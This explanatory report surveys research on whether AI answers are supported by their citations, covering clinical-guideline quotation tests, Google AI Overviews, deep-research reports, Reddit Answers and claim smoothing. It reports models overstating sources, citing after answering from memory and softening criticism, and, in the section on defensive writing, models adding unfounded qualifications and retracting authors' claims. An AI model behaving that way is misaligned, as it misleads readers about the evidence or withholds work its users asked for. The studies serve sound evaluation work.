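| Model | Claims | Genuine quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported, changed prompt | Fully supported or recovered by search |
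|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 581 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 433 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 78.6 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 522 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 68.7 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 85.1 |
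| Claude Sonnet 5 | 657 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 46.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 724 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 47.7 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 45.8 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 631 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 25.8 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 29.3 |

The three lowest-ranked models often failed before anyone could check whether a passage supported the claim. About a third of the quotations from GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 weren't in the cited section. Haiku also tended to add a closing summary without citations, and GLM-4.7 Flash sometimes cited nothing.

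The other eleven models attached a genuine quotation to at least 90% of their claims, so they differ mainly in how well those quotations support the claims. In the clearest case, all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

Across the fourteen models, 7,049 claims had a genuine quotation, and most failures of support among them were partial. The judge found full support for 55% of the claims, partial support for 43% and no support for 118, or under 2%. It found two contradictions. A reader who checked only that each quotation was real and on the right subject would therefore miss most of these failures.

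Of the 3,145 shortfalls, 2,725 (87%) were additions. Another 293 claims made a statement stronger, 115 widened its scope and 12 turned an association into a cause. Opus 5's results had the same pattern: 347 were additions, 40 made a statement stronger, 9 widened its scope and 5 added causation.

These proportions may not hold for other kinds of answers. Scope errors tend to become additions when quotations are short. Clinical guidelines also consist largely of recommendations, which probably give a model few associations to misstate as causes. A test on summaries of medical studies could show many more causal errors.

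Sentence length accounts for about a sixth of the gap between Opus 5's strict support rate (38%) and GPT-5.4's (77%). The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, but 52% of Opus 5's claims with a genuine quotation had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of sentence lengths and kept its own support rate at each length, its overall rate would have been about 45%. Opus 5 also quoted slightly more than GPT-5.4, attaching about 285 characters of quotation to each of these claims compared with about 260.

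### How much the judge matters

In the study, DeepSeek V4 Flash selected the guideline sections, picked out the claims, judged their support and searched for missing evidence. It was also one of the fourteen models tested. To see whether this distorted the results, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3 judge the same claims. The table gives each judge's strict support rate, which covers only claims with a genuine quotation.

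| Answers from | Judge: DeepSeek V4 Flash | Judge: GPT-5 mini | Judge: Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 76.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.5% | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8% | 38.9% | 29.6% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own answers about five points higher than GPT-5 mini scored them. It also scored Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers about six points higher than GPT-5 mini did, so there is little sign that it favoured its own. The three judges ranked the models in a similar order, and the wide gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 appears in all three sets of scores.

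The exact rates are less certain. Grok was the strictest judge for every model, but the comparison with human labels suggests that even DeepSeek was slightly too strict. Of the 30 claims that DeepSeek had labelled partially supported, the two research team members who labelled the sample judged four or five to be fully supported. If DeepSeek was equally strict with Opus 5, the strict support rate for Opus 5 would be 46–48%, not 38%. This is a rough estimate, because the 30 claims came from a sample covering all the models.

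### Searching the text the models had read

A claim can go beyond its quotation and still have support elsewhere in the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for the missing evidence for partially supported claims that added something to their quotations. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the question, the claim and every section that the answering model had read, and it copied out any supporting text. Software then confirmed that the copied words were in those sections.

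Opus 5 had 345 such claims, and the search returned text for 316 of them. Adding the 244 claims that already had full support gives 560 of 658, or 85.1%. The other models with few missing quotations ended between 81.6% and 92.8%. The three weakest models still ended below 45%, partly because the search skipped claims without a genuine quotation.

This suggests that the guidelines contained most of the information Opus 5 added, but the model quoted too little of them for a reader to verify it. The result doesn't show whether the model took the information from the guidelines or already knew it from training.

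The 85.1% figure is less reliable than the 37.1% figure. The software check confirms only that the copied words exist, and Zhang and colleagues report no human review of whether they support the claim. They also explain that the model looks for support only for the part of the claim that lacked it, but in the printed prompt they ask for text that supports the whole claim. The first task is easier, because a matching detail could come from a passage about different patients. Still, the broad finding would hold even if a fifth of the 316 recoveries were wrong, since Opus 5 would still reach about 75%.

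After the search, 98 of Opus 5's claims still lacked full support. Of these, 54 were overstatements, 31 were additions, and 13 had no genuine quotation. The search didn't cover overstatements, so some of them might also have support elsewhere, for instance if another section makes the same recommendation more firmly.

### Asking for quotations that cover the whole claim

The original prompt asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes" and changed nothing else. The share of fully supported claims rose for every model except GPT-4.1 mini.

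With the new prompt, Opus 5's score rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, but part of that gain is probably chance. It scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% in three runs with the original prompt, and the improvement over their average is about 13 points instead of 17. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained only 1.1 points, less than the difference between its own repeat runs. Each model was run only once with the new prompt.

The main results therefore partly reflect an instruction to keep quotations short. But even with the new wording, nearly half of Opus 5's claims still lacked full support.

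### Google AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied AI Overviews, the short written answers that Google places above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 queries from Google's US list of trending searches. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%, and was much more likely to return one when the query was a question.

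The researchers saved each overview and the pages it cited. Grok 4.1 Fast then split the overviews into claims and compared every claim with the text of all the cited pages. It could check 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews:

| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less precise terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
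| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | The retrieved text doesn't address the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The Ambiguous and Incorrect claims together make up the 4.1% that conflict with at least one cited page. One such claim in an overview was that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

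Xu and colleagues report that 89.0% of claims are consistent with their sources, counting both Clear and Vague claims as consistent. But many Vague claims go beyond what their sources say. One example in the checker's instructions pairs the claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera with a source that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". The source could be true even if the camera was not among the upgrades. In a real case, an overview said the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end at 10:30 p.m., but the source that mentioned this time was describing the 2025 ceremony. If every Vague claim counted as lacking full support, the share of faulty claims would rise from 11.0% to 15.4%.

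Unsupported claims were spread across many overviews. In 41.9% of overviews, every claim was consistent with the sources, and the median overview had 93.3% of its claims supported. Only 205 overviews, or 2.7%, had fewer than half their claims supported. The credibility of the sources was only weakly correlated with the share of supported claims, at about 0.05.

Some of the apparent faults come from the method, because Xu and colleagues did not retrieve posts or videos from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which supplied 14% of the cited pages. About 60% of the Incorrect and Omitted claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. They calculate that the overall fault rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3% if the missing pages supported all of those claims.

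That lower limit is too low. An unread video could supply evidence for an Omitted claim, but it can't remove a contradiction with another cited page. Excusing only the Omitted claims gives a lower limit of about 6.7%.

Live information caused more false alarms. An overview might correctly give the current temperature from Google's weather data, but the cited weather page would have changed by the time the researchers saved it. In the Climate category, which is largely weather searches, the checker found only 48.2% of claims consistent, compared with 94.8% for Health and 93.7% for Politics.

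Other errors could make the fault rate too low. In a sample of 100 overviews, two annotators found 273 facts that the claim extractor had missed, so about one fact in six went unchecked. The checker matched the human label on 98 of 100 claims, but the sample included only 20 claims with each label. One of the 20 Clear labels was wrong. At that rate, more than 4,000 of all the Clear labels would be wrong, although a sample of 20 is too small to give a precise rate.

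The human check of the Omitted claims is also hard to interpret. The annotators used the references that the checker had matched to each claim, but the checker was instructed to list none for an Omitted claim. Xu and colleagues don't explain what the annotators read in those cases. If the annotators didn't search the pages themselves, they couldn't have noticed evidence that the checker had missed.

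### Deep-research reports

A deep-research tool runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested fourteen models on this task, using questions from two public benchmarks. For each page a sentence cited, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

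The eleven frontier models did well on the first two tests. At least 94% of their links worked, and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. The third test was much harder, with pass rates from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The three open models scored between 24.4% and 51.4%, but they often failed to produce a report with citations.

The number of questions behind these results is unclear. Onweller and colleagues mention 130 queries, but they report success rates of 83.3% and 16.7% for some models, and no whole number out of 130 gives either percentage. All the success rates fit a set of 30 queries. If there were 30, the open model Pixtral Large produced only five usable reports.

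The amount of text the judge read matters even more. The researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the relevance test. They don't state a limit for the fact check, but in their outline of the software, both tests use the same stored page content. If the cut applied to both, the judge missed any evidence past that point, and the true pass rates are higher than reported.

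Other choices make the test strict. The judge gives only a pass or a fail, and it fails a sentence when the facts are missing or uncertain. It also checks each citation separately, so two pages that support a sentence only when combined can both fail. The broad rule for pairing citations with sentences may add some failures.

The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand while adjusting it. They don't report how often they agreed with it, so its recall and false positive rate are unknown.

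### Accuracy at different search depths

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls a model could make while preparing its report. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as a web search. They tested two models at seven limits and measured the share of citations that passed the fact check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
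| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points between the lowest and highest limits, and Opus 4.6 fell by 22. Nearly all the links still worked, and at least 92% of the pages were relevant at every limit. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline occurred between 2 and 10 calls. It then changed little up to 100 calls before dropping again. Opus 4.6 declined more steadily.

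The direction of the effect is consistent enough to take seriously, but its size is uncertain. Onweller and colleagues give no citation counts or confidence intervals for this experiment, and a report made with only two tool calls may contain very few citations. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 passes out of 14, and Opus 4.6's 80.0% could be four out of five. If the counts were that small, a few different verdicts could change these starting percentages substantially.

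The judge may also have contributed to the decline. If deeper searches led the models to longer documents, cutting them to 5,000 characters would have hidden more of the evidence from the judge. Repeating the fact check with the full pages would show how much of the decline remains.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited four AI search engines and five deep-research tools, including products from OpenAI, Perplexity, You.com and Microsoft. Their software splits each answer into statements and makes two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other records which sources a language model judges to support it. Comparing the grids reveals citations to the wrong source, as well as statements supported by a source that the answer lists but doesn't cite for them.

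The share of accurate citations ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The share of statements that no listed source supported was 74.6% for You.com's deep-research tool and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The first measure is a share of citations and the second a share of statements, so a system that cites only a few of its statements can have fairly accurate citations and still leave most of its answer unsupported.

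The figures depend on about 80,000 verdicts from the language model. On 100 checks that people also made by hand, the model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate. The software couldn't read about 15% of the web addresses, so the researchers excluded those sources from any calculation that needed the page text.

### Other medical answers

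Wu and colleagues' earlier medical study used an automated checker called SourceCheckup. Two of the newer papers summarise its main result differently. Zhang and colleagues say half or more of the *responses* weren't fully supported, while Xu and colleagues say 50% to 90% of the *statements* in the responses weren't fully supported.

The first version is right because the range refers to whole responses. The rate for individual statements can be much lower, as it was for GPT-4o with web search. The second version is a small citation error because it applies a correct figure to the wrong unit.

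Zhang and colleagues also describe *VeriCite* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026), which tests citations in medical answers one sentence at a time with an entailment classifier. The classifier classified only a minority of the cited claims as following from their sources. This agrees with the low strict support rates for several models in the clinical quotation test, but the rate would also be low if the classifier missed paraphrases or evidence spread over several sentences.

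### Answers built from Reddit comments

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from comments on Reddit. They used a language model to turn posts from 20 advice communities into 10,000 short questions, and submitted each question three times. For the support test, they took 2,000 atomic claims from one of the three runs.

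They looked for evidence in three places:

- the comments that the answer quotes;
- the comments that it lists as sources without quoting them;
- the eight comments most similar to the claim among those in the retrieved discussions that the answer neither quotes nor lists.

A claim counted as unsupported only if none of the three groups supported it. This test is lenient because a reader who followed the answer's citations wouldn't see the third group.

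Two checkers gave very different results. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the small classifier, found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, while GPT-4o mini found 11.0% unsupported. Both rejected 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%. Goyal and colleagues sensibly don't choose a single figure from this range. Even 8.7% isn't a guaranteed minimum, since both checkers could be wrong about the same claim.

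Agreement between the two checkers, MiniCheck and GPT-4o mini, was moderate for the quoted comments (kappa 0.42) but very low for the comments that the answer had left out (kappa 0.09). Both found the highest rate of unsupported claims in financial answers, but the rate was 37.5% with MiniCheck and 13.5% with GPT-4o mini.

The audit also found that words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers. This change could lead to over-reading, because rewriting "this worked for me" as "this works" turns one person's experience into a general claim. The researchers counted words but didn't measure how often the rewriting changed the meaning.

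A single run also gives an incomplete picture of the tool. Two runs retrieved exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time for questions from large communities and 24.6% of the time for questions from small ones. The answers were usually almost identical if the posts were the same, but the text nearly always changed if they differed, so another run would have produced many different claims to check.

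### Why the rates differ

The 37.1% for Claude Opus 5 and the 89.0% for Google's overviews come from different methods, so they don't show that Google's system is more careful. In the clinical study, the judge read a few hundred characters of quotation for each claim. In the Google study, the judge read every cited page that the researchers could retrieve, and the median overview cited eight pages. The method matters a lot even for the same Opus 5 answers, which score 37.1% for full support from the quotations, 85.1% after a search of the guidelines, and 97.7% if partial support is enough.

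| Source of difference | What the studies did | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Span size | Zhang and colleagues used short quotations. Xu and colleagues used all the cited pages they could retrieve. Goyal and colleagues included comments that the answer didn't cite. | More text makes support more likely, but harder for a reader to find. |
| Unit | Zhang and colleagues judged sentences. Xu and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues judged atomic claims. Wu and colleagues also judged whole responses. | One unsupported detail makes a whole sentence or response fall short of full support. |
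| Denominator | Onweller and colleagues counted pairs of sentences and citations. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues reported separate rates for citations and statements. | A rate for citations can look good even when most statements have none. |
| Partial support | Zhang and colleagues gave it a separate label. Xu and colleagues counted Vague claims as consistent. Onweller and colleagues allowed only a pass or a fail. | Counting partial support as a pass hides over-reading. Counting it as a failure groups small additions with claims that have no support. |
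| Unreachable pages | Zhang and colleagues had a fixed collection. Xu and colleagues couldn't check social media and video pages. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded pages they couldn't read. | Missing pages can make supported claims look unsupported. Excluding them leaves some citations untested. |
| Query type | The clinical questions had answers in the guidelines. The Google queries were trending searches, about half of them on sport. The deep-research questions needed several sources. | Questions with a clear answer in one document are easier to support. Live information is hard to check later. |
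| Checker | Each study used different models and instructions. Goyal and colleagues got 28.8% and 11.0% from two checkers on the same claims. | A change of checker can alter a rate more than a change of system. |

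## Why models claim more than they were given

A support rate counts unsupported claims without explaining them. Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

- The model adds a detail it learned in training, then attaches a citation that looks suitable.
- The model drops qualifiers while condensing a source.
- The retrieved text doesn't contain the answer, but the model answers anyway.
- The retrieved text supports the claim, but the model cites too little of it.

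More than one can apply to the same sentence.

### Citations added after the fact

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then searches for matching text to cite. They looked for it in Command-R+, which Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave the model 1,444 questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages. It wrote each answer first without citations and then again with them.

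Wallat and colleagues then tested whether matching words alone could attract a citation:

1. They took a phrase the model had cited, such as "Carl Weathers" in its answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
2. They added the bare phrase to a document that the model hadn't cited for it, such as an article about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document among the sources.
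4. If the new answer contained the same phrase, they checked whether the model cited the altered document for it.

| Document that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, according to the model, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for a different phrase | 525 | 290 (55%) |

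As a control, they gave the model only the altered document. It reproduced the phrase in 14–21% of cases, versus roughly 30–40% with the originally cited documents. They concluded that most of the altered documents didn't contain the claim.

The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not where the model got its answer. In the *Rocky* example, the model still cited its two original sources alongside the Nixon article, so it could have learned the actor's name from them. The claim in the paper's abstract that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness" is therefore too strong. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation in one condition, not a share of the model's ordinary citations.

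van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as it decided whether to cite. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant one-sentence document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other. After each swap, they measured whether the model became more likely to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

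Whether the model included a citation depended heavily on the same name appearing in both the document and the question. The question's wording was identical in both runs, but swapping the model's internal representation of "Uganda" at that point could restore or remove the citation. The representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of the model involved in citing, more than 90% of missing citations appeared and the answers hardly changed. This suggests that partly separate processes in the model can determine what it answers and whether it cites.

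However, the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two routes overlap. The task also made matching names a good strategy, because irrelevant documents were about different subjects. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't name the capital. The result comes from one small model, which was given one document at a time.

### Qualifiers lost in summarising

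A cited answer usually condenses its sources and can easily leave out a hedge or a description of the patients. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most were summaries of abstracts, drawn from 200 in scientific and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles.

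They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- reported the result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

In one example, the source reports that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses and the duration.

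Peters and Chin-Yee also tried a prompt that told the models not to introduce inaccuracies. The table gives the number of generalised conclusions for 100 medical abstracts:

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind. They didn't test this. Claude models were the exception throughout, and their summaries of abstracts didn't differ significantly from the originals.

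For the full articles, the researchers could compare the models' summaries with human ones, because experts had already summarised the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds differ from probabilities, so the models' summaries weren't five times as likely to contain one, although the researchers describe the result that way in the abstract. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share.

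The test also counts some harmless changes. One original text reports that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and the summary's present-tense "does not significantly increase" counts as a generalisation. The rates therefore measure how often models broaden a conclusion, not how often they mislead readers.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest thing to a replication on newer ones is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* by Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), which studies long research reports. They say a report "smooths" its evidence when it draws a conclusion stronger or broader than its cited documents, taken together, justify. For each main conclusion, their software searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports or limits it. A judge model then gives a score from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They consider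 a score of 3 or more materially misleading.

On one of their four sets of questions, the results were:

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Newer models still have the problem, but the ranking of developers has changed. Claude was the most faithful in the 2025 summaries, while here both Claude models smoothed more than the GPT models. The tasks differ too much to conclude that Claude got worse.

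The rates may be too high, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge scored that high. Two annotators also disagreed fairly often, giving the same score to 58% of 73 claims.

Smoothing was also more pronounced when a user asked which of two methods "appears more promising and why". This wording assumes that one method is better, and the models tended to leave out qualifications while defending their choice.

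Models may drop qualifiers because they overrate broad scientific statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models consistently rated such statements higher than laypeople did. This is consistent with the dropped qualifiers in the summaries, but nobody has shown that models that rate broad statements more highly also write more of them.

Models also soften criticism. For *Citing Less Critically* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to write replacements. The models saw the neighbouring sentences and some details of the paper, and had to choose which works to cite. Human authors used 19% of their citations to disagree with earlier work or draw a contrast with it, while the models used 11–17% of theirs this way. When the human sentence was critical, the replacement was supportive in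 12.5–31.1% of cases. When the human sentence was supportive, the replacement was critical in only 3.6–7.6% of cases.

Guessing alone wouldn't explain that difference, because supportive and critical citations were about equally common in the human papers. But the evidence is indirect, because the models didn't receive the original cited paper and often chose another one. The study shows that the models prefer supportive sentences, but it doesn't show that they misread a source.

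### Answering without enough text

A model can also claim too much without dropping a qualifier, when the retrieved text doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer to the question from the information in it, even if that information is wrong. The definition depends only on the question and the text, so a system can apply it before writing an answer.

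The standard for sufficient text is fairly strict. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer "What country does Ali live in?", because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition correctly to 93% of 115 test cases, so the researchers used it to sort three larger sets of questions. In one set, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text.

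Larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well when the text was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, but they were still right in a surprising 35–62% of cases. A citation check would still mark many of these correct answers as unsupported.

Memory explains only some of the correct answers. Models still got many questions right after Joren and colleagues removed those the models could answer without documents. On the remaining questions, a model might have combined a clue in the text with something it knew, or guessed correctly. The models date from 2024 and the questions have short answers, so the rates may not apply to current systems. It is also harder to judge whether a text is sufficient for a long answer, because the text may cover the main point but lack a detail that the model adds.

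Research agents can create this problem by citing pages they haven't opened. In the tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, too short to include many of a study's limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write their reports again, with the full documents, with instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or with both. The table gives the share of claims scoring 3 or more:

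| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Giving the models the full documents removed only about a fifth of the smoothing, so missing text can't be the whole problem. The models often left out limitations that were in the text they were given, which suggests that summarising is also a cause.

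### Citing too little of the evidence

In Zhang and colleagues' clinical test, most of the support missing from the quotations was elsewhere in the text the models had read. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) studies this error separately from wrong answers. In one example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the right date but cites only the second document leaves out the evidence that Kinshasa is the capital.

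They tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, giving each model about 20 documents per question. To exclude wrong answers, they measured what share of the necessary documents the models cited when they answered correctly:

| Model | One document needed | Chain of two to four documents | News questions, usually two documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87% | 94% |
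| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 81% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 76% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 49% | 61% |

Most models cited almost perfectly when one document was enough. When the answer depended on a chain of facts, they tended to cite the document that contained the words of the answer and omit the documents that led to it. They also tended to give too few citations overall.

Buchmann and Gurevych expected models to cite less well when they already knew the relevant facts from training. The results were mixed for questions that needed one document, but for the chains, models cited better when they already knew the facts. Knowing an answer therefore doesn't necessarily lead a model to cite carelessly, which complicates the idea that post-rationalisation explains most bad citations.

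Models may also draw on more evidence than they cite. Buchmann and Gurevych studied attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. On two sets of longer answers, one method based on these weights was at least five percentage points better than the models' own citations at identifying supporting passages.

### Training that rewards confidence

All four problems could be worse if training favours complete, confident answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to one full of hedges. They cite earlier studies in which this training made models overconfident or less able to express uncertainty.

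Their evidence for the idea is weak. They argue that a model still in development should overgeneralise less than a finished one, and note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview, did better than most of the other new models. But a preview has usually already had a lot of this training, and one model isn't enough to establish a pattern. A better test would compare versions of the same model before and after the training, using the same sources and questions.

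Liu, Chen and colleagues mention a related possibility, sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people and please them. They also point out that human scientists criticise each other politely and that models may exaggerate this habit, but they don't settle on a cause.

### When models are too cautious

Some recent models also make the opposite mistake, adding qualifications that have no basis in the text they were given. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. They counted the unsupported qualifications each model added, such as a new doubt about an experiment.

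In paragraphs analysing results, the original authors and GPT-4o both wrote 0.04 of these qualifications per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.08, GPT-5.5 wrote 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30. Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish the text, the extra qualifications disappeared. Most of them returned when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy, even if it didn't mention reviewers.

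Some of the caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared a sample of the changes with the full papers. They agreed that 18 of Astra's changes were retractions, and both judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

A very cautious answer can still over-read a source by inventing a doubt. If it adds that a study didn't account for patients' diets, that is a new claim about the study and needs support like any other. Only softening a claim is usually harmless for a citation check.

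Three models appear in both this study and the one on smoothing. GPT-5.6 Sol smoothed less than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, but it added more unsupported qualifications when revising results. This could mean reducing one error increases the other, but three models on two different tasks are weak evidence.

Liao and colleagues can't tell which part of the training caused the defensive style. But when another model deleted only the qualifications from paragraphs, AI reviewers gave the revised versions lower scores, so training on such scores could encourage qualifications. The incentive explanation is therefore hard to test without knowing whether the graders rewarded confidence, which would lead models to overclaim, or looked for overclaiming, which could lead them to qualify too much.

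### Finding the cause in a particular answer

To find out why a claim lacks support, a developer needs a record of everything the model received, not just the cited span. The developer first searches that record for the claim, then runs the question again with something changed.

| Likely cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Detail added from training | The detail is nowhere in the text, and the model gives it again when it answers without documents. |
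| Qualifier lost in summarising | The text makes the same point with a hedge or limit that the answer lacks. |
| Not enough text | The text doesn't answer the question, and the unsupported claim disappears when the developer adds a passage that does. |
| Too little cited | The text supports the whole claim, but the cited span supports only part of it. |

The first and third causes often occur together, because a gap in the text leads the model to use its memory. If the claim remains after the developer adds a passage with a different answer, the model is probably relying on memory. The developer can also test for this by changing a fact in the source. If the drug X passage gave 3,100 adults instead of 2,400 and the answer still said 2,400, the number could not have come from the passage.

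Each test needs several runs because answers vary. In the experiment by Wallat and colleagues, 30–37% of the new answers lacked the original phrase, although the researchers had changed or added only one document.

In the drug X answer, the claim about inflammation has no basis in the passage, so the developer should ask the question again without the passage. "Cuts" looks like a summarising error, since the passage contains the "may" that the answer leaves out. The change from "adults with type 2 diabetes" to "people with diabetes" also looks like a summarising error, but the model may have copied "people with diabetes" from the user's question. Asking about adults with type 2 diabetes instead would show whether the answer's wording follows the question.

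## Correcting an answer and preventing the error

An editor can repair a flagged claim by changing its citation, its wording or both. The order below starts with the repairs that keep the most information:

1. Search the rest of the cited source for the missing support. If it is there, extend the span or add a second one.
2. If the source makes the same point in a weaker or narrower form, rewrite the claim to match it.
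3. If the source doesn't make the point, look for another source that does.
4. If no source turns up, delete the claim, or keep it and mark it as the writer's own inference.

After every change, the editor should rerun the support check on the new wording and span. If the source contradicts the claim, the editor can go straight to the second step and replace the wrong figure or name.

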